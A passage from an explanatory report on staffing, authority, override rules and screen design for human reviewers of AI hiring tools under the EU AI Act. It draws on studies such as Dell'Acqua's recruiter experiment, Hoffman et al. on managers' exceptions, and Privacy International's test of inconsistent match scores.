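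Nobody has established how much of the increase AI caused. Tyler also blames a weak graduate job market, candidates who apply first and decide later whether they want the job, and employers' efforts to reach more people. In Ashby's data for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the sharp rise came between 2022 and 2023. Perry's account of AI's role relies on what recruiters report, without a hard statistic.

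AI may also make each application harder to judge. Josh Millet, who runs the testing company Criteria, told Fortune (2026) that hiring teams spend more time on applications and learn less from each. He sells an alternative to CVs, but recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) had a similar complaint about irrelevant applications, which one called "such a time suck". If hundreds of applicants ask a chatbot to fit their CVs to the same advert, keywords no longer distinguish them, and the recruiter has to compare specific projects, dates and responsibilities instead. Three minutes may be too little time to do that.

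### Caseloads and seconds per file

Gem's *Key takeaways from the 2026 Recruiting Benchmarks Report*, also from a vendor, reports an average of 13.4 open roles per recruiter, and finds that recruiters handle 93% more applications than in 2021, in teams that are 14% smaller. The table shows the reading time for 13 vacancies like the example, and the time available per file if the recruiter has only 2.5 hours per vacancy, the time needed for the shortlist.

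| What she reads | Files per vacancy | Hours per vacancy | Hours for 13 vacancies | Seconds per file in 2.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist | 50 | 2.5 | 32.5 | 180 |
| Shortlist and sample | 120 | 6 | 78 | 75 |
| All applications | 400 | 20 | 260 | 22.5 |

Ashby's customers take a median of 56 days to make the first hire for a business role. If the recruiter works through her 13 vacancies in eight 40-hour weeks, reading every file takes 81% of her time, not counting interviews. Reading only the shortlists and samples takes 24%, and reading only the shortlists takes 10%.

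Many recruiters have a lighter load than this. Those in Ashby's data for Europe, the Middle East and Africa make roughly four to five hires a quarter. With 170 to 254 applications per hire, spending three minutes on every application would take about two and a half to five hours a week. That is a substantial amount of work, but it is feasible. An employer should calculate the hours for its own vacancies before accepting that nobody could read every application.

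Time per file shrinks quickly if applications increase and reviewers' hours do not. Gem's 93% increase would cut three minutes per file to 93 seconds. *For every 10 jobs, there are 2,539 applicants* (Royle, 2026) cites a Greenhouse estimate that applications per recruiter rose 412%, which would leave 35 seconds. These estimates differ too much for either to be a safe basis for planning. HRTech Edge also describes a vendor's report in which overloaded recruiters often read only the first wave of applications, so applying late can hurt a candidate as much as a low score.

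The six or seven seconds per CV often quoted in career advice is, at best, the length of a recruiter's first glance, after which they either drop the CV or keep reading. Employers therefore can't use it to estimate how long a proper review takes. An average over all files has a similar weakness, because it mixes obvious rejections with difficult decisions. Experiments that record the time spent on each file give better measurements, but they show how long people do spend, which may be less than they should.

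### An experiment with 181 recruiters

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua tested how recruiters' effort changes with the quality of their tool. He hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform, most of them in the United States and all with at least a year's experience. Each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job. He paid them for one hour at their usual rate, $40.25 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

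Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so that he would know which decisions were right. The recruiters had to decide, on maths ability alone, whether each person was good enough to interview. They clicked buttons to reveal parts of each CV, so he could record what they opened and how long they took.

He randomly gave each recruiter either no tool or one that was right about 75%, about 85%, or more than 99% of the time. Recruiters with a tool knew how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback after each decision. The results cover the other 32 applications and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. In the table, the figure for each tool is the average for recruiters without one plus his estimate of that tool's effect.

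| Tool | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| Right about 75% of the time | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Right more than 99% of the time | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% tool, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. They did not open significantly more sections of the CV, so they seem to have spent the extra time on much the same information.

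The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. If the two tools had the same effect, a gap at least as large as the one between 75.4% and 74.4% would appear about half the time. Dell'Acqua's conclusion that the better tool led to worse decisions relies instead on a ten-point scale that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. Recruiters without a tool averaged 7.08. The 75% tool added 0.29 points and the 85% tool added 0.08, and the difference between the tools was borderline statistically significant.

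The recruiters with the 85% tool did not do worse than those without AI, contrary to a claim in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*. Collins (2024) quotes the claim in *Human-AI collaboration* and gives the actual figures alongside it.

Experienced recruiters gained less from the better tools. With the 85% tool, they were right 1.0 percentage point more often than experienced recruiters without AI, while less experienced recruiters gained 2.5 points. With the near-perfect tool, the gains were 10.9 and 16.8 points. Experienced recruiters gained more only with the 75% tool, by 3.1 points compared with 0.4. Many of these differences could be chance. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that experienced recruiters think more independently, which helps when the tool is often wrong and hurts when it is almost always right. That fits the results for the near-perfect tool well, but it describes people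 who trusted the tool too little rather than people who relied on it and stopped paying attention.

Recruiters followed the near-perfect tool in about 85% of cases, the 85%-accurate tool in 74% and the 75%-accurate tool in 53%. The last figure is surprisingly low, because a recruiter who is right 72% of the time and a tool that is right 75% of the time would agree in about 61% of cases even if the recruiter never saw the tool's advice, provided their errors were independent. Some recruiters may have reacted against a tool they knew was often wrong.

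### Why effort falls as the tool improves

Dell'Acqua explains the loss of effort with a model of a rational reviewer. She can accept the tool's advice without effort, or spend effort *C* studying the file, which always gives her the right answer. A correct decision is worth 1 to her. If the advice has a probability *e* of being wrong, accepting it is worth 1 − *e* on average, and studying the file is worth 1 − *C*. She therefore studies the file only if *e* is larger than *C*.

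Suppose *C* is 0.2 and, to simplify his model, that all of a tool's recommendations are equally likely to be wrong. With the 75% tool, *e* is 0.25, so she studies every file and is always right. With the 85% tool, *e* is 0.15, so she accepts everything and is right 85% of the time. The better tool leads to worse decisions because checking is no longer worth the effort. With a perfect tool, she is always right without any effort.

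This result depends on how much careful reading improves accuracy. If a recruiter who studied every file alongside the 75% tool were right only 80% of the time, she would do better by blindly following the 85% tool. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that perfect checking is a simplification and argues that the tension remains without that assumption. But his recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own, so in this task the model gives little reason to prefer the worse tool.

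Collins draws the opposite lesson. The recruiters were right 74% of the time with a tool that was right 85% of the time, so he would take them out of simple prediction tasks like this one. He has a point if only accuracy matters. But in real hiring, no test score settles who is suitable, so an employer seldom knows how often its tool is right. Review also has purposes that this experiment didn't measure, such as detecting discrimination and making someone answerable.

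Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions described the 85% tool as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the 75% tool as performing "well" with "some mistakes". The wording may have mattered more than the percentages. He is more confident in the finding about time.

The study is still a working paper. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a 2026 article from Harvard's HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua was a postdoctoral fellow, cites it as a 2022 working paper.

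*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) later tested part of the same idea outside hiring. In the experiment, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements as true or false, with an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was undecided, but this loss of effort was too small to outweigh the value of better information. In a second stage, participants were right 72.3% of the time with the AI's estimates and 68.9% without them. Both experiments found a loss of effort, but only Dell'Acqua's suggests that a better tool leads to worse decisions, and that evidence is weak, so an employer has little reason to buy a worse tool to keep its recruiters alert.

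### Checking when errors are rare

Other work outside hiring suggests why people stop checking. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports interviews with people who use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Participants said they checked less when they were short of time, when little was at stake, and after the AI had repeatedly done well. Some chose to do this, while others noticed only afterwards. One participant became more careful again after the AI cited an article that didn't exist. These are people's own accounts, so they can explain the behaviour but not show how common it is.

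In the basic model of *Counting the Bandages* (2026), each further minute of checking removes the same share of the remaining errors, and people stop when another minute is no longer worth it. If the AI becomes more accurate, people check less, by just enough that they still overlook the same number of errors per 100 outputs. Below a certain error rate, they stop checking altogether. Experiments have yet to confirm these predictions, which change if errors become easier or harder to find as checking goes on.

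An awkward consequence of the model is that a recruiter may spend no time on files below the cut-off. Suppose that each minute of reading halves the chance of overlooking an error, and that she keeps reading until the chance of a wrong decision falls to 5%. On the example shortlist, 20 of 50 recommendations are wrong, or 40%, so she needs three minutes on each to get to 20%, then 10%, then 5%. Below the cut-off, only 10 of 350 recommendations are wrong, or 2.9%, which is already under her limit.

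Her behaviour is reasonable if all errors matter equally, but it means that every candidate the AI missed stays rejected. The employer therefore can't let recruiters decide how much time to spend on files below the cut-off. It has to set aside hours for those files and tell recruiters that it's normal to find nobody in most of them.

### Ways to make the hours fit

Adding staff time is the most direct way to provide the support that Article 26 of the AI Act requires. At the $40.25 an hour that recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study charged, reading the 70-file sample would cost about $140, and reading all 400 applications would cost about $805. For a recruiter with 13 such vacancies over eight weeks, the samples add nearly six hours a week, so an employer would need about one extra recruiter for every seven. The employer can show an inspector the number of files, the minutes for each and the hours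 in the rota.

Paying for the time doesn't guarantee that recruiters use it. Dell'Acqua paid recruiters for an hour, which allowed about 80 seconds per application, yet no group averaged much more than 30 seconds. An employer may need to keep other work out of the review hours and use a screen that slows the reviewer down. Onrec's *AI agents are entering recruitment. Where should human judgement begin?* (2026), a trade article, recommends including checking and corrections when calculating how much time a tool saves. Otherwise the employer may promise its managers savings that are possible only if nobody reviews the tool's recommendations.

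Cutting the shortlist from 50 people to 25 lets the recruiter spend six minutes on each in the same 2.5 hours, at no extra cost. But even if the tool filled all 25 places with suitable people, 15 of the 40 suitable applicants would fall below the cut-off, compared with 10 before. The employer could point to the extra minutes per file as evidence that it supports the reviewer, while a person reviewed fewer of the tool's decisions. A shorter list makes more sense if the recruiter spends the time she saves on rejected files.

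Employers can also try to attract fewer unsuitable applications. Tyler describes eligibility quizzes, realistic job previews and shorter application periods. Asking applicants whether they hold a legally required licence saves work for both them and the employer. If such measures halved the 400 applications without losing suitable people, reading the remaining 200 would take 10 hours. Closing a vacancy early is riskier, because it favours people who hear about it first and can apply at once. Some employers use automatic scores from online tests to reduce the number of applications to read, but someone then has to oversee that cut-off too.

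Reviewing only uncertain cases has the best experimental support, though not from hiring. Agarwal and colleagues got the most accurate results by letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sending the rest to people, who also saw its estimate. This approach was right 74.9% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone. Showing people the estimate made little difference, since accuracy was 74.7% without it. The researchers calculated that with a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, people would receive far fewer cases and add almost nothing to the AI's accuracy.

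Seeing the AI's answer can undermine this kind of review. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that an AI had answered with low confidence, including 76 it got wrong. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers made them 17.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right, but did not clearly improve their accuracy when it was wrong. A recruiter reviewing uncertain applications should judge them before seeing the score.

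In the example vacancy, she might read the 75 applications ranked 26th to 100th, which takes 3.75 hours. She would catch some errors near the cut-off, but would miss a candidate the tool ranked 300th with high confidence because the parser dropped the candidate's diploma. The employer would also be giving its reviewer enough time for only 75 people, while the software alone decided about the other 325. That may be defensible under Article 26, but under data-protection law, it still matters whether a person really took those decisions.

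The last option is to leave the tool switched off. Recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* often said that generative AI created as much work as it saved and did not bring them better candidates. One still searched manually after using it, to be sure of the quality. Without the tool, recruiters have no recommendation to defer to, but their own biases remain and someone still has to read the files. Reading 400 applications takes 20 hours, which many employers won't pay for, while reading 70 takes three and a half. An employer could therefore use the tool only for vacancies with more than about 70 applications.

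## Deciding who may overrule the tool, and on what grounds

A recruiter who has time to read an applicant's file can still do little for the applicant if she isn't allowed to act on what she finds. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to make sure reviewers have competence, training and authority, but leaves employers to decide who may overrule the tool, for what reasons, and who bears the risk. The research seems to point both ways. A person can correct the tool's mistakes only by overriding it, yet in a study of 15 firms, the managers who most often overrode a job test made the worst hires.

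### A junior recruiter and four conditions

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person oversees a system effectively only if she meets four conditions. She needs the ability to change the outcome (causal power), enough knowledge of the situation to see what to do (epistemic access), the ability to choose an action and carry it through (self-control), and the desire to do what the role requires (fitting intentions). The framework is conceptual rather than experimental, but it works well as a checklist.

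Suppose a recruiter in her first year reviews the 50 shortlisted applications in the example vacancy and a random sample of 70 from below the cut-off. She has taken the vendor's half-day course. She may remove people from the shortlist, but has to email her manager to add anyone. Her employer judges her by how quickly she fills posts.

The recruiter has causal power over the shortlist but hardly any over the sample. If her manager usually refuses her requests, or answers after the rejection emails have gone out, her right to ask is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, because it only seems to make a difference. Lack of power may also affect how people understand their work. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a drone experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a crash, than those who had one. The employer could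 let the recruiter add applicants to the interview list herself.

The reviewer's epistemic access is weak because the vendor taught her how to use the software, but nobody explained the job being filled. She can't tell whether two years at a small firm are worth more than four at a large one. An hour with the hiring manager before she starts reading would help more than another software course. She also needs to see the original CV beside the parsed record so she can catch input errors, such as a dropped diploma. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act mentions interpreting the system's output but not its input.

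Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone supervising self-driving vehicles, whose work is so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander. Reading rejected files is similarly uneventful because nearly all of them were rightly rejected. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects self-control to stimulating work and autonomy, so the employer might split the reading into short sessions and let the reviewer choose their order.

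A reviewer may have good intentions but also a target for hiring quickly, and every applicant she adds delays the hire. Sterz and colleagues describe a conflict of roles in which an HR manager must invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness, but can correct it only by inviting people who seem less suitable. They find little about intentions in the AI Act, which regulates conduct. An employer still influences its reviewers' intentions through the targets it sets.

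A more experienced recruiter would know the job better, but under the same rules she would have no more power, and she would face the same dull work and the same target. The employer therefore can't fix the arrangement just by choosing a better person. Sterz and colleagues consider the first three conditions sufficient for moral responsibility, so an employer that withholds them has little ground for blaming the reviewer.

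### The managers who made more exceptions

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) provides the best-known evidence against giving reviewers wide discretion. It covers 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants took an online test of technical skills, personality and cognitive ability, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. HR managers saw the rating and could ignore it. The data cover nearly 266,000 hires. About a third were made after the test was introduced, when 445 managers chose from some 400,000 applicants.

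The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare hires made with and without it. The test lengthened how long new workers stayed by just over 25%. This matters because the median worker at these firms left after 99 days, and the first weeks were spent in paid training.

An exception meant hiring one applicant over another with a better colour. Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. She has made three exceptions, because she hired the yellow applicant over three greens. The most she could have made is 19, by hiring both reds and one yellow. Her exception rate is 3 divided by 19, or 16%. The average in the study was 22%.

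Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people whose tenure was 6% to 7% shorter, even compared with colleagues at the same location who had similar applicants. The test also helped less at locations that followed it less closely. It lengthened tenure by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at one with a rate one standard deviation higher.

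Hoffman and colleagues use a simple model to explain why this pattern suggests bias or error. A manager values each applicant at

(1 − *k*) · *a* + *k* · *b*,

where *a* is the applicant's value to the firm, *b* is whatever else attracts the manager, and *k* is the weight she gives it. Take a green applicant with *a* = 7 and *b* = 0, and a yellow one with *a* = 6 and *b* = 3. A manager with *k* = 0 hires the green applicant. With *k* = 0.4, the green applicant is worth 4.2 to her and the yellow one 4.8, so she makes an exception and the firm gets the weaker worker. The attraction need not be prejudice, since *b* can also represent an honest misreading of an interview. If managers made exceptions only because they knew something the test did not, those who made more of them should have hired better people.

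The researchers also looked at applicants whom managers first passed over and then hired in a later month. Compared with the red applicants hired ahead of them, greens stayed roughly 14% longer and yellows roughly 12% longer. Greens stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate is imprecise. Managers also did not seem to be accepting shorter tenure in return for higher productivity. Among 62,427 workers with data on hourly output, output was not noticeably higher where managers made more exceptions.

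The study records hires but not job offers, so if every green applicant turned the job down, hiring a yellow one would look like an exception. The result held when the researchers kept only groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes this explanation less likely. A larger limitation is that these employees did one simple task alone, and Hoffman and colleagues expect managers' own information to be worth more in complex jobs. The managers also generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their hiring mistakes. Because the results are averages, some managers may still have made good exceptions.

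### Fixed formulas against overall impressions

Psychologists have studied the same question for decades by comparing two ways of combining information about a person. The mechanical method applies a fixed rule, such as averaging three test scores, while the holistic method relies on somebody's judgement. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 17 studies containing 25 samples. The table gives the average correlation between each kind of prediction and the later result, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

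| Predicted result | Fixed formula | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |

The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and often had more information than the formula used. Some of these averages rest on few people, and under the strictest statistical correction the formula's lead disappeared for two of the outcomes studied, but its lead for job performance is too large to ignore.

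Kuncel and colleagues attribute experts' weaker predictions largely to inconsistency. An expert gives one candidate's work history great weight and another's hardly any, and these adjustments usually make the prediction worse. Earlier research found that a formula built from an expert's past judgements predicts better than the expert does. People are good at collecting information, however, so a recruiter who finds that the parser dropped a diploma should correct the record and have the tool score the application again, instead of estimating how far the diploma should raise the candidate's ranking.

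*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants rejected the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials. In about two-thirds of those trials, the advice was correct. The experimental conditions changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they told good advice from bad. An employer that only encourages its recruiters to override more often may therefore get more mistaken overrides as well as more correct ones.

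### What the tool can't take into account

None of this evidence helps an applicant whose record is wrong. A formula combines only the information it receives, so a recruiter who can see that something in the record is false or missing has a good reason to overrule the result.

Unusual careers are a harder case. An army medic may have done most of what a civilian paramedic does, but under a job title the tool has rarely processed. Disability can also distort a score, for instance when an applicant with a visual impairment takes a timed online test without the extra time she needs. EU equality law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for disabled applicants, so an employer that follows such a score could break the law. The tool may also be faulty, perhaps because an update changed how it reads dates. Overriding one score is then not enough, because the same fault affects everyone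 with similar dates.

The experts in Kuncel and colleagues' studies often had more information than the formula used and still predicted worse, so extra information justifies overruling the tool only if it is strong evidence. Below the cut-off in the example vacancy, 10 applicants are suitable and 340 are not, a ratio of 1 to 34. For a recruiter to be right more often than not when she promotes one of them, what she has noticed must be at least 34 times as common among suitable applicants as among unsuitable ones. A well-written cover letter is far too weak, but a required licence that the parser dropped might be strong enough if its absence was the main reason for the low score.

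### Choosing from an algorithm's list in Sweden

Overrides can also undo any fairness a tool achieves. In *After the algorithms*, Bursell and Roumbanis (2024) studied diversity in hiring at a large company with many sites, where recruiters made their choices after an algorithm. Bursell, a sociologist at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, described the results in Nordic Labour Journal's *AI in recruitment*. The company was one of Sweden's largest food retailers, and most of the jobs were at checkouts and in warehouses.

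Applicants answered questions about mandatory requirements and took a personality test, and some also took a problem-solving test. An algorithm calculated how well each person met the requirements and gave recruiters a list of those who qualified. People with non-European-sounding names did no worse on the tests and appeared on the list in proportion to their share of applicants. The recruiters then discarded a disproportionate number of them, but invited women in proportion to their share of the list.

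The company ran its traditional process in parallel, with recruiters controlling every step, and diversity was greater there. The algorithm's list was proportionate, but the combination of an automatic list and a human choice did worse, so the result doesn't simply favour the algorithm over people. The study used only numerical data and can't explain the difference. Bursell suggests that recruiters who run the whole process may create diversity in their own way, even if that way isn't the most meritocratic.

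Another possible explanation is the kind of discretion recruiters had. The Swedish recruiters chose from a finished list, so they could discard people the algorithm had approved. Jobindex's recruiters in Denmark could search for more people after seeing the tool's list, and those searches produced the best gender balance. The comparison is weak evidence because the two studies measured different groups in different kinds of work. Still, it is a reason to watch removals from the shortlist at least as closely as additions to it.

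The employer's hiring goal may also matter. Ruhr University Bochum's *Publication in IJHRM* (2025) describes an experiment in which 139 people with HR expertise made 278 recruitment decisions. A reliable AI tool promoted diversity only with accompanying measures, such as explanations that took diversity into account or a brief to find people with high potential instead of filling many posts.

### Why a language model's ranking is different

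The test that Hoffman and colleagues studied had a record of predicting how workers would do, so their results shouldn't be cited in defence of just any tool that ranks CVs. The vendor had matched applicants' answers with later performance and used the questions that predicted it best. Among workers who had left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. An employer that asks a general language model to rank 400 CVs may get a good ranking, but it can't know whether it has without comparing the model's rankings with later performance.

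A language model's ranking may not count as mechanical in Kuncel and colleagues' sense, because their formulas treat every candidate the same way. A model that reads free text can weigh the same experience more heavily in one CV than in another, or change a score when the wording changes. An employer can reduce this problem by having the model extract facts, such as years of experience and licences held, and using a fixed formula to weigh them.

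Research on résumé screening with language models found many of the gender and race disparities documented in older hiring algorithms, according to the literature survey in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026).

The findings about people apply to AI hiring tools better than the findings about the tests do, because recruiters are no more consistent when their software is unproven. Before an employer restricts overrides, it should ask the vendor how many people in similar jobs the vendor has followed after hiring, and how well their scores predicted their job performance. If the vendor can't answer, the employer should give the score less weight and have recruiters rate each applicant against a fixed list of requirements.

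### Recruiter or hiring manager, one reader or two

The hiring manager knows the work and later sees how the new employee performs, so she can learn from a bad choice. The recruiter knows the tool and sees it used for many vacancies, which makes it possible to notice when it keeps making the same mistake. A sensible division is for the manager to set the requirements before applications arrive and answer questions about them, while the recruiter decides whom to invite to interview. For a specialist post, the manager may have to read the applications herself.

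Having two readers meet to agree on an applicant is a weak safeguard. Kuncel and colleagues classify group consensus as holistic judgement, just as they do one person's judgement. If an employer wants two opinions, the readers should rate the applicant separately against the same requirements, and the employer should combine their ratings using a rule agreed in advance.

A recruiter should be able to add candidates from below the tool's cut-off on her own, but a colleague who hasn't seen her decision should read the file of anyone she wants to remove from the tool's recommendations. If she wrongly adds someone, the interview will probably reveal the mistake and waste only an hour or two, whereas nobody will find out if she wrongly removes someone. Checking 20 removals at three minutes each takes one hour.

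Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms might limit the discretion of managers who make many exceptions. For high-risk systems in the EU, a strict limit would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, which requires a power to override. An employer could instead ask for a second opinion when a recruiter overrides the tool unusually often.

### What training should cover

General knowledge of AI is a poor substitute for knowing the tool in use. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 HR managers in Germany, who worked with different versions of a recruiting dashboard. Managers who rated their own AI literacy higher understood the dashboards less well when tested, and overconfidence may explain the result. An employer should not choose its reviewers by asking who feels comfortable with AI.

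Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who encountered a system's errors during training became better at finding them later. An employer could have recruiters judge 20 old applications, including several that the tool scored wrongly, and then explain the errors to them. The set should also include applications that the tool scored correctly, or recruiters will learn only to distrust it. Recruiters also need to practise overriding the tool, for example by reopening a rejected file and correcting a parsed record.

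### Who pays for a bad override

Suppose an interview costs the employer €150 in staff time and another suitable candidate is worth €1,000 to it. If the tool rejects an applicant who has a 40% chance of being suitable, inviting the applicant anyway gains the employer €250 on average (0.4 × 1,000 − 150). But the recruiter who sends that invitation runs a 60% risk that the hiring manager will complain about a wasted interview, and nobody will ask her about the applicant if she lets the rejection stand. She will be tempted to follow the tool even when the employer would gain from an override.

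The employer can correct this by taking responsibility for the consequences of reasonable overrides. It should judge recruiters on many decisions together, and count wrong recommendations they accepted as well as good ones they rejected. Hoffman and colleagues propose more feedback on the quality of hires and a closer link between pay and performance. Feedback seems safer. A bonus for hires who stay long could make recruiters avoid anyone with an unusual career, and *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes the effect of incentives on people who make decisions with AI advice as largely unexplored.

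### Reasons for overriding, accepting or both

Many employers would ask for a written reason only when a recruiter departs from the recommendation. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after each override may stop overriding when they fear they can't explain their decision well. A rule meant to prevent careless overrides could then encourage careless acceptance. Asking for a reason only when a recruiter accepts the recommendation would encourage careless overrides, and the overrides that worry Hoffman and colleagues would go unexplained.

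The better rule is to require a short reason for every decision, written before the recruiter sees the score. She doesn't yet know whether she agrees with the tool, so the extra work can't push her toward or away from its recommendation. At 20 seconds each, reasons for the 120 files would add 40 minutes to six hours of reading. If her decision differs from the recommendation, she then adds a sentence about what the tool seems to have missed.

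Companies and recruiters would like a practical rulebook for such decisions. In *Designing a responsible AI assisted hiring pipeline*, Maddii (2025) reports that Anna Via, head of AI at the Spanish job board InfoJobs, thinks the tools are still too complex and unfamiliar for a rulebook that covers every system and context. A general test is still possible. A reviewer has sound grounds for overruling the tool if they name a requirement of the job, point to evidence that somebody else can check, and would make the same decision for any other applicant with the same evidence.

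### A five-year gap, ranked 180th of 400

Suppose the example vacancy is for a payroll specialist. The advert asks for three years of payroll experience, knowledge of current tax rules and skill with a particular program. One applicant ran a payroll with that program for nine years, then spent five years caring for a relative. She took a course on the current tax rules this spring. The tool ranks her 180th, but the recruiter finds her file in the random sample.

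The recruiter first compares the parsed record with the CV and finds no error. According to the vendor's instructions, the score gives most weight to jobs held in the last five years, which explains the low rank. The advert doesn't ask for recent employment, but the gap still matters because payroll rules change often and someone who left five years ago may not know the current ones. The candidate's course is enough to justify an interview despite that concern, and the manager can test her knowledge there as with any other candidate. The recruiter adds her to the list.

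Without the course, the same gap would have meant the applicant didn't meet a stated requirement, so the recruiter could properly have let the rejection stand. The table compares grounds the recruiter might write down.

| Written ground | Decision | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Nine years of payroll work with the required program; course on current tax rules this spring. The score favours recent jobs, which the advert does not require. | Invite | Sound. Each fact relates to a requirement, and a colleague can check it. |
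| Impressive personality, would fit in well. | Invite | Unsound. It names no requirement and could hide a personal preference. |
| Deserves a second chance after caring for her family. | Invite | Unsound. It is kind, but it doesn't show that she can do the job. |
| No evidence that she knows the current tax rules. | Reject, if she had not taken the course | Sound. The advert asks for this knowledge. |
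| Out of work for five years, so probably not committed. | Reject | Unsound. It is a guess about her character. |

The last ground also carries legal risk. HCAMag's *Is your AI hiring system making you racist?* reports a warning that employers pass over disabled people and women who have taken maternity leave because of gaps in their CVs, and that AI could repeat this. A rule against gaps may be indirect discrimination if it puts such groups at a disadvantage and the employer can't justify it. The recruiter should record only what the decision requires. Health data have special protection in EU law, and she can mention the gap without recording whose illness caused it.

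If recent employment doesn't matter for this applicant, it doesn't matter for anyone else who applied. The recruiter should therefore search below the cut-off for other people with at least three years of payroll experience and a long employment gap. The employer can then ask the vendor to change how the score treats gaps, so that the next recruiter doesn't have to make the same override.

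## Designing what the reviewer sees

A recruiter can overrule the tool only on evidence she notices, and the layout of her screen affects what she notices. The same application can appear as a red label on page eight of a list, or as an open CV with a space for her opinion. The provider designs most of the screen and has a legal duty to design it in a way that enables oversight, but an employer can usually change some of it.

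### Ten identical applications

The campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, for *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026. In January and February, two staff members used free trials to create ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. They applied to every listing with the same CV, and again with a CV written by ChatGPT. Both platforms give each applicant a match score, out of 10 on Talenteria and as a percentage on Manatal.

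| Platform and job | Scores for the staff member's own CV | Scores for the ChatGPT CV |
|---|---|---|
| Talenteria, legal officer | 5.5 to 7.23 | Up to 0.44 points apart |
| Talenteria, technologist | 1.9 to 3.3 | 4.57, with one at 4.4 |
| Manatal, technologist | 28% for eight of ten, two others different | Included both 55% and 78% |

Talenteria also gave different scores to the same CV submitted ten times to one listing. In its AI video interviews, the same scripted answers for the legal officer job scored between 4.9 and 6.0, although the AI's follow-up questions differed and the delivery of the script would also have varied.

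The variation in scores matters most near a cut-off. When the researchers told Talenteria to reject anyone below 6, two of the ten identical legal officer applications scored below 6. (The software left both unsorted instead of rejecting them, which looks like a separate fault.) A recruiter who sees a score of 5.5 can't tell that another run might have given the same person 7.23. If an applicant has a 20% chance of scoring below the cut-off on each run, and the runs are independent, using the middle score of three runs cuts that chance to about 10% (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104).

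The ChatGPT CVs scored higher than the staff members' own CVs on both platforms, even though one had a placeholder instead of a degree. Privacy International calls this "AI favouritism", but the comparison was uneven. According to its *Technical Annex* (2026), the staff members' CVs only listed education and jobs, while ChatGPT was given the entire job advert. A person who copied the advert's wording by hand might have raised their score as much. Either way, a recruiter may be seeing a high score only because the CV resembles the advert.

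Talenteria and Manatal both added a written summary of how the applicant matched the job. The wording varied between identical applications, and neither platform explained how it turned the text into a score. One Talenteria summary, shown beside a score of 7 out of 10, noted that the applicant had less than three years of relevant experience and lacked depth in human rights work. On Manatal, adding a language requirement raised an applicant's score from 60% to 70%, although the CV listed no language qualifications.

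The AI's assessments were also the default. A recruiter could watch an interview recording and move the applicant to another folder, but couldn't replace the score with her own. Privacy International points out that a colleague who took over the vacancy might see a low score in the "accept" folder and suspect a mistake.

Manatal did not respond to the findings. Talenteria (2026) acknowledged that scores may vary somewhat and argued that human reviewers also weigh the same CV differently. It denied favouring AI-written CVs and attributed their scores to matching terms. Since the test, it had switched to newer OpenAI models, begun extracting more specific criteria from each job description, and let recruiters override the match score. It releases a new version about once a month, so the results may not describe the current product, and an employer's own check would go out of date just as quickly.

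The test used two people's CVs and two products, so it can't show how common the problem is. But ten identical applications are enough to show that a score depends partly on the run that produced it.

### Exact scores and coloured labels

Showing a score to two decimal places is misleading when identical applications score 1.73 points apart. A vendor could round the score or show the range from several runs. It could also replace the score with a label such as "recommend", but a label can hide real differences.

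In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four language models on 210 artificial résumés for 14 jobs. They removed required qualifications or added preferred ones, and asked each model for several kinds of judgement. Scores out of 100 reflected the changes better than yes-or-no answers did. For a software engineering job, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when they removed three required qualifications, yet its answer was still "shortlist" every time.

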